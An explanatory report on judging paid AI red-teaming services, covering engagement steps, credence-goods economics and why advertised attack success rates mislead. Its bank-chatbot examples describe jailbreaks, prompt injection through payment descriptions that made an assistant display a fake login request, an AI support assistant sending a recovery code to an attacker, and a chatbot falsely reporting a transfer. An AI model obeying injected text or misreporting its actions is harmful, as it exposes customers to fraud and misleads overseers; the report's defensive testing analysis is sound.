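# Judging the quality and coverage of paid AI red-teaming services

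## What does a buyer of AI red teaming pay for?

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system on purpose, with its owner's permission, to find behaviour the owner does not want. A tester might spend a week trying to talk a shop's chatbot into refunds that the shop does not owe. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines the practice as structured and often adversarial testing to find flaws, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. The name comes from American military simulations during the Cold War, in which the enemy side was red and the home side was blue. Computer security borrowed the terms, and AI developers later borrowed them too, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In August 2023, thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON signed up to attack eight language models in a contest that the White House co-hosted.

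A company without its own red team can pay a vendor to do the work. What the buyer gets varies a good deal, partly because the term is loosely defined. The US Defense Department's lexicon on ai.mil calls AI red teaming an "evolving term" for various testing exercises, so two vendors can sell quite different work under the same name.

### A bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank runs a customer-service chatbot that answers questions about fees but can also list a customer's transactions, freeze a card, change a phone number and move money. These powers are realistic. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) simulates a bank whose AI agent has 17 such tools and 698 internal policy documents. The four agents it tested withstood between 49% and 65% of the fraud attempts.

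A similar failure occurred in May 2026, when attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. Krebs on Security (2026) described a video that appeared to show an attacker telling the assistant to link an account to a new email address, and the assistant then sending a one-time code to that address. Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* lists 20,225 people as affected. According to CyberInsider (2026), Meta said that the recovery tool worked as intended and that the bug was in a separate code path.

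Meta's explanation is relevant to what a tester should attack. The *target system* is the whole product under test, including its instructions, filters, data sources and tools. At the bank, it includes the language model and the software that carries out the transfers the model requests.

A *jailbreak* is an input that a user gives a model to get it to do what its rules forbid. For example, a caller might persuade the chatbot that it is in a training mode where identity checks do not apply. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. (NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, because its definition of prompt injection also includes instructions that a user types into the chat.) The security firm Blue41 found a case at a European bank. Its testers sent a customer two cents and put instructions in the payment's description.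 When the customer asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the assistant read the description and displayed a fake request to log in again.

Three more terms describe the test itself. A *threat model* is a description of who might attack, what they want, and what access and resources they have. For the bank, this might be "a stranger who knows a customer's name and birth date, has no password, and wants control of the account". The *judge* is the person, rule or model used to decide whether an attack succeeded, such as an automated check for a changed phone number in the database. A *finding* is one reported weakness, with evidence and a severity rating, such as "the chatbot changed the phone number without an identity check in 7 of 20 attempts; high severity".

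### The engagement, from scope to retest

The bank's engagement follows roughly the eight steps in OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a foundation that publishes advice on software security.

The engagement begins with scoping. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the work of Microsoft's internal red team, advises starting from the harm and working backwards to the attacks that could cause it. The bank fears stolen money, hijacked accounts, leaked data and wrong advice about disputed payments. Vendor and bank turn these into threat models: a stranger with stolen details, a payer who can write text into a payment description, and an ordinary customer who gets a harmful answer by accident. The choice of whom to imitate determines much of what the red team can find. CSET compares it to testing a bank vault,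 where a team playing burglars needs lockpicks and one playing con artists needs the personnel files. To save money, the bank excludes its mobile app and every language but English from the test.

The bank must also decide how much access to give the testers. IEEE's *Penetration Testing* distinguishes black-box testing, where the tester knows only the target's identity, from white-box testing, where the tester has full documentation and source code, with grey-box testing in between. The bank chooses grey-box testing and provides a copy of the chatbot, a few dozen fictional customers and a list of the tools. The copy has to match the live product, and OWASP asks for the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration. Even small conveniences in the test set-up can change the results. In *FraudBench*, one model withstood 64.5% of attacks when it was given the relevant policy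 documents, and 51% when it had to search for them as a working agent would.

The vendor then attacks the system, sometimes with a single message and sometimes over a conversation in which each request looks harmless by itself. One of Pai and Xian's simulated callers admits that the money in an account is someone else's payroll, and later asks for a transfer between two accounts in the same name. The agent should refuse because of the admission, although the transfer would otherwise be fine. The vendor also plants text in payment descriptions and sends it through the bank's ordinary payment route, so that it goes through the same filters as a real attacker's text. Because a language model can answer the same message differently each time, the testers repeat their attempts.

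The vendor has to judge whether each attempted attack succeeded. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual automatic methods: a keyword search, a trained classifier, or a second language model that evaluates the reply. For a bank, the reply is often poor evidence of what happened. A chatbot can report a transfer that never took place, and a judge that uses only the transcript would record a successful theft. A worse error is to pass a conversation as safe when the agent has carried out a forbidden action. Pai and Xian warn of this error in their own preliminary results, which rest on a model's reading of transcripts. The bank should therefore ask whether the vendor checked the tool calls and account records.

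Once an attack succeeds, testers need to rate its severity. *Aegis* (2026), a work on AI voice agents, gives its judge written rules for bank scenarios. Under those rules, an agent fails if it moves money without a valid login, and it also fails if it helps with homework. Both count as successful attacks, but only the unauthorized transfer is urgent. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that severity is harder to rate than in ordinary software because the tester may not know how often a prompt will work, why it worked or which similar prompts would, and because people disagree about what counts as harm. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali write in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) that most red-teaming benchmarks are general-purpose and miss failures in finance that a legally or professionally plausible request can draw out.

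The vendor now writes its report. OWASP asks for each finding to include the steps to reproduce it and the rate at which it recurred, and for the report to name the threat categories that nobody tested. Some vendors provide full logs of prompts and replies, but others provide only summary scores, which don't give the bank enough information to check a verdict.

The bank usually makes the repairs itself. Microsoft's red team, for example, only identifies risks and leaves the remedies to the product teams. For the payment-description flaw, Blue41 discussed several remedies with its client, including keeping unneeded transaction text away from the model and restricting the links it may display. The vendor then retests, and Blue41 reports that the repairs worked. A retest can come soon after the bank accepts a finding. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a flaw in another bank's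 chatbot that the bank fixed within hours of acknowledging the report, though it had at first thought the flaw affected only the user who triggered it. But a retest that replays only the original prompt may show only that the bank has blocked that wording, so the vendor should also try variants.

At the end, the bank has a list of findings with evidence and ratings, a note on which repairs passed the retest, and perhaps the logs. The chatbot itself is unchanged unless the bank has repaired it.

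### Consultants, platforms and crowds

Vendors deliver AI red teaming in three main forms, and many combine them. Consultants study the particular system and devise attacks for it, usually with the help of software. Automated platforms commonly use the design that Purpura and colleagues describe, a loop in which one model writes an attack, another scores the target's reply, and the first revises its attack. Crowdsourced services bring in many outside testers, sometimes members of the public, who work under set conditions. *Reality Check* (2025) calls this public red teaming. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that many buyers struggle to tell whether a vendor can test a real system or only run a packaged set of jailbreaks. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* (2026) tries to clear up this confusion.

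### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

Three neighbouring services can look like red teaming on an invoice.

A fixed benchmark tests every system on the same prepared cases and produces a score. It is cheap to repeat and good for comparing models. A bank could use one such benchmark, *FraudBench*, to choose between two models. But its cases concern a synthetic bank with synthetic rules, so the bank could not tell from the score whether its own chatbot lets a stranger change a phone number. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a benchmark measures harms somebody has already defined, whereas red teamers can look for new ones.

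A conventional penetration test attacks networks and software to find known kinds of flaw, such as an outdated component or a missing permission check. AI red teaming can uncover the same flaws. In one of Microsoft's red-teaming operations, the weakness in an AI video service was an old version of a video-processing library, which let an attacker reach internal resources through a crafted file. OWASP recommends combining the two. A buyer who orders only one should at least know which, since a vendor that sends prompts to a chatbot may never examine the server behind it.

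An audit compares a system or an organisation with a written requirement. The security-testing guide by Souppaya and Scarfone (2008) separates finding vulnerabilities from verifying compliance with a policy. An auditor could confirm that the bank has a rule about identity checks and keeps records of them, while a red teamer tries to get past the check. Audits also need an agreed standard, and participants in a workshop that CSET (2025) held in December 2024 acknowledged that red teaming had no best practices to serve as one.

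### What makes the work good

Finding something is rarely difficult. Leal (2026), in *I Tested 24 AI Banking Chatbots; They Were All Exploitable*, set up 24 models as bank assistants and broke every one, though success rates ran from 1% to over 64%. So the mere presence of findings says little about the vendor. A buyer is paying for several separate qualities:

- True findings. The weaknesses in the report exist, and the vendor has caught a large share of those that matter.
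- Few false ones. Engineers do not lose a week to a transfer that the chatbot only claimed to have made.
- Coverage, the share of relevant harms, attack routes, languages and system parts that the test examined. The four agents in *FraudBench* stopped six to eight of nine prompt-injection attacks but only one or two of nine attempts to pass illicit money through an account. A vendor that tried only the first kind would have described a much sounder chatbot.
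- Novelty. The vendor found weaknesses that the bank could not have found by running a public list of jailbreaks itself.
- Reproducibility. The bank's engineers can make the failure happen again, at something like the reported rate.
- Useful severity ratings, which put the hijacked account above the homework help and tell the bank what to repair first.

A service can be strong in one of these qualities and weak in another. A platform that sends fifty thousand prompts may cover a great deal but overwhelm the bank with false alarms. A skilled consultant may find one surprising new attack but never test the card-freezing tool.

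### Why a clean report is not proof

One successful attack proves that a system has a flaw, but no number of failed attacks can prove that it has none. If an attacker gets a chatbot to change a stranger's phone number, and the database records the change, the flaw exists no matter who found it or how long it took.

Part of the reason is chance. Suppose a message defeats the chatbot once in a hundred tries. A tester who sends it a hundred times still has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of missing the flaw. That calculation assumes the tester has thought of the message. No one can try every possible message and conversation, and a different payment description or a longer conversation may succeed where the tested ones failed. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work on the stronger claim that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt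 will elicit it. The bank may also change the model next month. CSET therefore calls red-teaming results a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions, and warns against treating them as an assurance of safety.

The bank can narrow the gap by taking some decisions away from the model. If separate software refuses every transfer that lacks a valid login, testers can send requests straight to that software and check its rule without guessing what a caller might say to the chatbot. OWASP recommends this test. The login rule does not help when a fraudster has talked a verified customer into a payment, because the chatbot then has to detect that something is wrong.

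Failed attacks are still evidence about a system's security. How strong that evidence is depends on who attacked the system, for how long and with what tools.

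## Why is it hard to tell a good test from a poor one?

A company that lacks the skill to attack its own AI system also struggles to judge the work of the vendor it hires. Economists have studied this problem for half a century, mostly as it affects customers of car mechanics, doctors and taxi drivers.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A coat is a search good, because a shopper can inspect it before paying. Wine is an experience good, because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Car repair is the usual example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment.

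*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) points out that economists use the term "credence good" in two ways. Some apply it where buyers do not know what they need but can tell whether the purchase worked. Others apply it where buyers know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it, as with organic food. A bank that buys red teaming has both problems. It does not know whether its chatbot needs two days of testing or six weeks, and afterwards it cannot easily see how thorough the testing was. The bank is also worse off than the car owner in one way, because a badly repaired car soon breaks down again, while a chatbot with an undiscovered flaw keeps answering questions about fees.

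### How hidden quality drives out good sellers

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes how hidden quality can affect a whole market, using the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons" in American slang) but buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less, and more of the better cars leave the market.

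The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) gives a simple example with two levels of quality, which can be applied to red teaming using invented prices. Suppose a thorough test is worth $100,000 to a bank and costs a vendor $80,000 to deliver, while a superficial test is worth $20,000 and costs $10,000. If banks could tell the two apart, both would sell at a profit. If they cannot, and half of all vendors sell superficial tests, a bank will pay at most the average value, $60,000. A thorough vendor would lose at least $20,000 on every job, so it leaves the market or starts selling superficial tests too. Once banks realise that only superficial tests remain, they will pay no more than $20,000.

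In general, let λ be the share of low-quality vendors, and let w_L and w_H be what low- and high-quality tests are worth to the buyer. High-quality vendors leave the market when their cost exceeds the average value of a test, λw_L + (1 − λ)w_H. With the prices above, that happens once more than a quarter of vendors are low-quality.

Akerlof showed that trade can even stop altogether. In his example, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and every car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer as to its owner. At a price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers value that average at 1.5 × p/2, or three quarters of the price, so they refuse to buy. This happens at every price, so no cars are sold, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

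The model does not fit red teaming exactly. Akerlof's sellers know the quality of what they sell, but a red-teaming vendor cannot count the flaws it missed any better than its client can. A weak vendor may therefore sell superficial tests in good faith. Even so, a thorough vendor has to charge more for work that looks the same.

Neighbouring trades show signs of this confusion. *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, by Knowles, Baron and McGarr, found that clients of penetration testers were getting ambiguous and inconsistent services, and traced the problems to the beginning and end of engagements. Lancaster University's summary of the study, *Ethical hacking industry needs greater professional standards*, reports that providers were as dissatisfied as clients, and that clearer terms would let clients compare equivalent services. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from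 Britain's technology department (DSIT), lists quality, skills and access to information among the problems of firms that check AI systems for others. This evidence shows that the conditions for Akerlof's argument are present, but not that good testers are leaving.

Akerlof also listed institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. In security testing, the closest equivalent to licensing is accreditation. A brand name works partly because disappointed customers can take their business elsewhere, but the bank would first have to discover that its test was poor.

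### Too little service, too much, or a false bill

In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) distinguish three ways the seller of a credence good can fail a buyer.

Undertreatment is service that falls short of what the buyer needs. A vendor might send several thousand one-line jailbreaks to the bank's chatbot but never hold a long conversation with it or plant text in a payment description. The bank would get a long report on attacks that a serious fraudster might not bother with.

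With overtreatment, the buyer pays for extra service that is worth less than it costs. For example, a library's chatbot might have no tools and only be able to repeat opening hours from a public web page. Six weeks of attacks by specialists might turn up a few embarrassing replies, but these would hardly justify the fee.

Overcharging means billing for services the seller did not provide. For example, a vendor might run a standard scan overnight and invoice for ten days of expert work. The client loses only money if the scan was all the system needed, but otherwise is also left with a system without the expert testing it needs.

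How a vendor is likely to cheat depends on what the buyer can observe. A mechanic who can bill for a part he never fitted has no reason to fit an unnecessary one, because fitting it would cost him money. Similarly, a red-teaming vendor that can bill for days it didn't work has no reason to work unnecessary ones. If the client demands proof of the work, the vendor will be more tempted to stretch out the engagement than to bill for work it didn't do.

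Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model leaves out two further problems. Experts may differ in ability, and clients may be unable to see how much effort an expert put into the diagnosis. Both problems are central to red teaming, where an honest vendor can fail for lack of skill.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose that 60% of chatbots like the bank's contain a severe flaw. When the flaw is there, a thorough tester finds it 80% of the time and a superficial tester finds it 20% of the time. Neither reports a severe flaw that does not exist. These figures are invented, but we can use them to compare exactly what each tester would report on 100 such chatbots.

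| Out of 100 chatbots | Thorough tester | Superficial tester |
|---|---|---|
| Severe flaw present | 60 | 60 |
| Flaw found | 48 | 12 |
| Flaw missed | 12 | 48 |
| Clean reports (40 sound chatbots plus the misses) | 52 | 88 |
| Chance that the flaw remains after a clean report | 12/52 = 23% | 48/88 = 55% |

A clean report from the thorough tester cuts the chance of a severe flaw from 60% to 23%. A clean report from the superficial tester could look identical, but it only cuts the chance to 55%, so the chatbot is still more likely to have the flaw than not.

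A clean report is also evidence about the tester. If the bank first thought its vendor equally likely to be thorough or superficial, a clean report should lower its confidence that the vendor is thorough from 50% to 37% (52/140), while a confirmed severe finding should raise it to 80% (48/60).

Many buyers have reasons to prefer the clean report anyway. A product team wants to launch on time, and a sales team wants a document to show customers. The superficial tester returns clean reports 88% of the time and the thorough one only 52%, so buyers who reward clean reports end up rewarding weak testing. Suppose a company rehires its vendor only after a clean report, and gives it a different system each time with the same odds of a flaw. The superficial vendor would have a 68% chance of returning three clean reports in a row, and the thorough one a 14% chance.

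Michael Spence's work on signalling explains why a clean report is a poor basis for choosing a vendor. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' summary of that work, a signal of quality can work only if it costs good sellers sufficiently less than bad ones. A clean report costs a superficial vendor less, because it can get one by doing less work.

If only 10% of chatbots had a severe flaw, the thorough tester would return 92 clean reports in 100 and the superficial one 98, so the bank would learn almost nothing about its vendor from a clean report. Paying by the number of findings would not easily solve this, because a vendor could then pad its report with trivial ones.

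### An experiment with 936 participants

Dulleck and colleagues ran a laboratory market for a credence good with 936 undergraduates, who earned real money. Groups of four buyers and four sellers traded for 16 rounds. In each round, each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or serious, but did not know which. Sellers posted one price for a cheap service, which cost them 2 points to supply, and another for a full service, which cost them 6. If the buyer agreed to trade, the seller learned how serious the problem was, supplied one of the services and charged one of the prices. A service that solved the problem was worth 10 points to the buyer, and an insufficient one was worth nothing. A buyer or seller who did not trade got 1.6 points.

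With no safeguards, purely selfish players should not trade. The seller would always supply the cheap service and charge the higher price. The cheap service solves the problem half the time, so it is worth 5 points to the buyer on average. Since prices were whole numbers, the buyer would pay at most 3. That leaves the seller with 1 point, less than the 1.6 for staying out.

The experimenters then switched four features on and off, in all 16 combinations. Liability required the seller to supply a service that solved the problem. Verifiability required the seller to charge for the service actually supplied. Reputation let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and competition let them choose among the four sellers. The table gives the results with none of these features and with each on its own. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that participants achieved.

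| Feature present | Buyers who traded | Efficiency | Undertreatment, when the problem was serious | Overcharging | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% | 88% | 7.08 |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | impossible | 75% | 7.77 |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | impossible | 6.44 |
| Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% | 62% | 7.14 |
| Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% | 79% | 5.35 |

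The market without safeguards did not collapse, partly because some sellers were honest. About 27% of sellers gave appropriate service in all 16 rounds. Liability made by far the largest difference, but buyers paid more for this protection.

In theory, verifiability should have worked just as well. Sellers could have removed the temptation to supply the wrong service by posting prices that gave them the same profit on both, such as 6 and 10 points. But about 95% of the price pairs they posted made the cheap service more profitable, and many sellers supplied it to buyers who needed the full one.

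Reputation brought in more buyers and reduced overcharging, but it did not reduce undertreatment. The buyers it attracted would have earned more, on average, by staying out. Competition lowered prices by about a quarter and increased trade, but it did not improve service either. Undertreatment rose from 53% to 73%, though the rise was not statistically significant. When buyers could also verify the service, competition raised efficiency from 16% to 34%, still far below the level with liability.

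### From student sellers to red-teaming vendors

Each of these features has a counterpart in a red-teaming purchase, though some of the results carry over better than others.

In a red-teaming contract, liability would mean that the vendor pays, or repeats the work, if it missed a flaw that the agreed test should have caught. The experiment's result on liability is its most promising but also the hardest to apply in business. The rules of the laboratory game prevented insufficient service, whereas in business someone has to discover the flaw and prove that the vendor should have found it. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020), a review of later research, concludes that liability is more robust than verifiability but describes similar obstacles in other markets. A repaired car may break down weeks later for an unrelated reason, and an owner with a long guarantee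 may take less care of the car. A similar dispute could arise if a bank changes its chatbot's instructions after the test.

In red teaming, verifiability means having complete logs and records of who did the work. With these, the bank could discover that a vendor had run a stock scan and billed it as ten days of expert attacks. But if the logs contain forty long conversations with the chatbot, the bank still doesn't know whether forty were enough. The pricing result also applies, because a vendor that makes more profit on a scan than on a consultant's time has a reason to recommend the scan.

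The students in the experiment could see only how a seller had treated them, not how it had treated others, so reputation there corresponds to a bank's own history with a vendor. Reputation probably works less well in red teaming. The students learned at once when a service had failed, and they reacted. After good service, 57% traded in the next round, compared with only 32% after undertreatment. A bank usually doesn't learn at once that its vendor missed a flaw, and neither do the other clients who supply references. sophron's *Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing* describes freelancers who charged less than $100 for a penetration test and had thousands of positive reviews. Probably few of those reviewers knew what the tester had missed.

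Competition corresponds to inviting bids from several vendors. The result is plausible here because buyers can compare prices much more easily than depth of testing. Evidence from real markets is mixed, though. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer's review includes a study in which German garages cheated less where they had more rivals nearby, and another in which the number of nearby dentists made no difference to unnecessary treatment in Switzerland. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that rigorous audits would make the safety of AI companies more visible, so that competition could reward higher standards and not just marketing. Likewise, buyers would have to be able to see the quality of vendors' work before competition could improve it.

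Unlike undergraduates, companies have lawyers and security staff, can insist on records, and buy from vendors with more to lose than a few euros. But professional sellers are not necessarily more honest than students. In another laboratory experiment in the same review, car mechanics supplied more unnecessary service than the other participants did. Buying on behalf of a company is not always safer either. Taxi drivers in Athens overcharged 37% of passengers who mentioned that their employer would reimburse the fare, compared with 20% of those who didn't mention it.

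The largest difference is that sellers in the experiment could diagnose the problem perfectly and at no cost, whereas diagnosis is most of what a buyer of red teaming pays for. A model by Pesendorfer and Wolinsky, also covered in the review, is closer to red teaming because its experts must make an effort that clients cannot see. If all the experts worked hard, no client would pay for a second opinion, and without second opinions the experts would have no reason to work hard. So in the model there are always some experts who make no effort. The experiment is therefore a better guide to which safeguards deserve a red-teaming buyer's attention than to how much each would improve the work.

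### The parts of a test that a buyer can check

The bank's engineers can rerun a well-documented attack, so they can soon catch false findings. This makes reported findings closer to an experience good, and it means AI red teaming is not a pure credence good. The difficulty is mostly in knowing which flaws the report leaves out.

Later incidents reveal some of the flaws that a test missed. If a thief gets into accounts through a payment description, the vendor may have missed that flaw, provided that it existed at the time of the test and was in scope. This evidence arrives late and covers only flaws that an attacker used and the bank noticed. A year without incidents may mean that the chatbot is secure, or that nobody has tried very hard to attack it.

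A second opinion is quicker. With the figures used above, a thorough team retesting a chatbot after another vendor's clean report would find a severe flaw 44% of the time if the first vendor was superficial, and 18% of the time if it was thorough. Finding a flaw is therefore some evidence that the first vendor was superficial, but a single retest can't prove it either way. The calculation assumes that the two teams' misses are unrelated, which is doubtful if both rely on the same public list of attacks.

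Two clean reports can match without either vendor doing any work, whereas in Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's model, two matching diagnoses are reassuring because experts who guessed would almost never agree. The threat of a second opinion may not be enough to keep vendors honest either. In the Swiss study, a patient who needed no treatment told some dentists that he was waiting for other dentists' advice online. Of those dentists, 27% recommended unnecessary work, compared with 29% of those he did not tell.

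But even incomplete information can help buyers. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that let participants delegate decisions to AI systems, some of them poor. Participants learned little from experience over ten rounds. When they could see each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, they avoided most of the poor ones. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, although it shrank when poor systems dominated the market. The accuracy figures in the experiment were true, but buyers cannot assume the same of figures that vendors supply about their own services.

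A bank can't calculate what share of its chatbot's flaws a vendor finds, because nobody knows how many flaws the chatbot contains. The bank could estimate the share by planting known flaws before the test and counting how many the vendor finds, but the estimate would only apply to flaws like those it thought to plant.

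## What does an advertised attack success rate tell a buyer?

The attack success rate that vendors publish is the share of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved in a test. If a vendor tries to get a bank's chatbot to do 50 forbidden things and the judge counts 10 successes, the rate is 20%. The rate depends partly on how secure the chatbot is, but a weak attacker can also lower it and a lenient judge can raise it, so a buyer can do little with the figure before learning how the vendor produced it.

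### A rate is an estimate

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat the attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that nobody can observe directly. They compare it to the result of a medical trial. If 65% of the patients survive for three years, doctors care about the figure because it suggests how other patients would do on the same treatment. Likewise, the bank cares less about the vendor's 50 goals than about how well the chatbot will resist attackers after the test.

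An attack success rate estimates a probability that depends on the attack goals, the conditions and the success criteria. The goals might be frauds against a bank, or a random draw from a public list of harmful requests. The conditions include the attacker's access, the number of tries and the target's settings. The success criteria determine whether a reply that promises a transfer is enough or money has to move. If any of these changes, the rate estimates a different probability, even for the same chatbot.

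The term "attack success rate" can mislead because the rate usually counts goals, not attacks. A vendor that sends 40 messages to achieve one goal and succeeds with the last normally records one success out of one.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of two attack success rates. First, the rates must estimate comparable quantities, a condition they call conceptual coherence. Comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another, for example, would not show which treatment is better. Second, each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity, which depends largely on the judge and on the choice of test requests. Published research often fails one of these conditions, and advertisements rarely give a buyer enough detail to check either.

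### One try or fifty

People use "attack success rate" for both the share of single attempts that succeed and the share of goals achieved at least once in K attempts. The second rate rises with K, so a vendor can get a more alarming number by making more attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 0.02, that chance is 2% for one attempt, 18% for 10, 64% for 50 and 98% for 200.

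A buyer may need the single-try rate or the rate over several tries, depending on the threat. The single-try rate suits an ordinary customer who stumbles on a harmful answer, but a fraudster can keep trying until something stops him. If the bank locks a session after five suspicious messages, the relevant figure is the 5-try rate, which is just under 10% when each try has a 2% chance of success.

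Chouldechova and colleagues found the two kinds of rate side by side in a well-known paper by Huang and colleagues, which compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Huang's team reported success rates of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for GCG, an established rival. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request. After 500 search steps, the team took a single reply to each request. Its own method leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. For each request, the team collected eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and gave the judge only the reply that a scoring model rated most promising. A request that works one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

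The comparison could not show which method was better. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models, the single-try attack success rate stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings. Most of the apparent gain came from generating many varied replies and keeping the best.

In their next experiment, they sent 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large study by Chu and colleagues to Llama 2 7B Chat, unmodified and 50 times each. They used a high temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. Within 50 tries, 83% of the requests had succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in Chu's study had scored 88% on this model with about as many tries, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The judges in the two studies were not identical, so the five-point gap means little. A vendor selling a sophisticated proprietary attack engine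 should be able to say how much better it does than simply repeating the request.

A buyer cannot use the formula alone to convert a single-try rate into a K-try rate. Suppose testers try the same 100 attack goals on two chatbots. On the first, attacks always succeed for two of the goals and never for the other 98. On the second, attacks succeed 2% of the time for every goal. Both chatbots have a single-try rate of 2%, but after 50 tries at each goal, the first chatbot's rate is still 2% and the second's is about 64%.

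Real systems lie in between. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial testing, describes work by Schaeffer and colleagues on this point. For a single goal, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially as K grows. The average success rate over many goals climbs far more slowly, because many of them are almost impossible to achieve in one try. In their model, −log(K-try rate) shrinks in proportion to K^(−b), where b is smaller when more of the goals are nearly impossible. A vendor that repeats its attempts should therefore report how often each goal succeeded, so that the bank could work out the rate for whatever number of tries it thinks a fraudster would make.

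### What a faulty judge does to the number

Most vendors cannot pay people to read a hundred thousand replies, so they rely on an automatic judge, and automatic judges make mistakes. Let a be the true probability that an attack succeeds. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. For single tries, the rate that the vendor will observe on average is

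observed rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Suppose a judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, and 5% of attacks on a chatbot succeed. Of 1,000 attacks, 50 succeed, and the judge recognises 45 of them. It also counts 95 of the 950 failed attacks as successes. The vendor therefore reports 140 successes, or 14%, but about two thirds of those were failed attacks.

When real successes are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. A judge that mistakes 10% of failed attacks for successes would give a perfectly secure chatbot a 10% attack success rate. Repeated tries inflate the figure further. If the judge's errors were independent from one try to the next, it would report at least one success against that chatbot on 65% of goals after 10 tries and on more than 99% after 50. A judge can also miss real successes. One that recognises only half of them and raises no false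 alarms would report a true 20% rate as 10%, which would make a vendor's protection look more effective than it is.

Using the same judge for two systems does not make their rates comparable, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured attack success rate is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. On the first, the judge counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes. On the second, it counts 90% and 30%.

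The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose results Chouldechova and colleagues discuss, scored one jailbreak with two judges. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% against Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge built on ChatGPT reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. The type of attack can also affect the measured rate. Jailbreaks that add gibberish sometimes confuse the target into a rambling, useless reply, which common judges count as a success.

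A vendor can estimate its judge's TPR and FPR by having people check a random sample of the verdicts, including "failed" ones. Solving the formula for the true success rate then gives a = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which corrects the 14% to 5%. For attacks meant to change an account, checking the account records avoids most of this error.

### Harmless requests in a harmful list

A test whose "harmful" requests are actually harmless is flawed even if its judge is perfect. Chu and colleagues designed their 160 requests to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, with ten requests for each of 16 kinds of violation. When sent once without a jailbreak, the requests succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. In some categories, they succeeded at least 80% of the time.

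Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that some did not clearly ask for anything forbidden. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how the subscription model of adult websites works. Chu's team had highlighted political activities as the category in which jailbreaks succeeded most against two of OpenAI's models, despite an explicit ban. Of the ten requests in that category, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case and clearly not in two, with the other seven borderline. Several asked only whether the model could do something forbidden, which it could confirm without doing it.

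A bank could end up paying for a filter that only makes its chatbot less useful. Suppose 30 of a vendor's 100 test requests are innocent questions that mention fraud or a dead relative's account, and the chatbot properly answers those 30 and refuses the other 70. The vendor reports a 30% success rate, then sells the bank a filter that blocks all 100 requests, and the rate falls to zero. The only change is that customers with innocent questions like these no longer get an answer. The Stanford chapter recommends including harmless requests on purpose and reporting how many of them the system refuses.

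Requests also differ in difficulty, which undermines the coloured charts that rank a system's weaknesses by category. If attacks succeed 40% of the time for fraud and 10% for privacy, the vendor may just have written easier fraud requests. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to setting a beginner's exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another.

### Zero out of fifty

The success rate measured in a small test can be far from the true rate. If attacks achieve none of 50 goals, the true rate could still be nearly 6%, because attacks on a chatbot with a true rate of 5.8% would fail on all 50 goals about one time in twenty. When no attack succeeds, dividing three by the number of goals gives a rough upper limit on the true rate, so a vendor needs about 300 goals without a success to argue that the true rate is below 1%.

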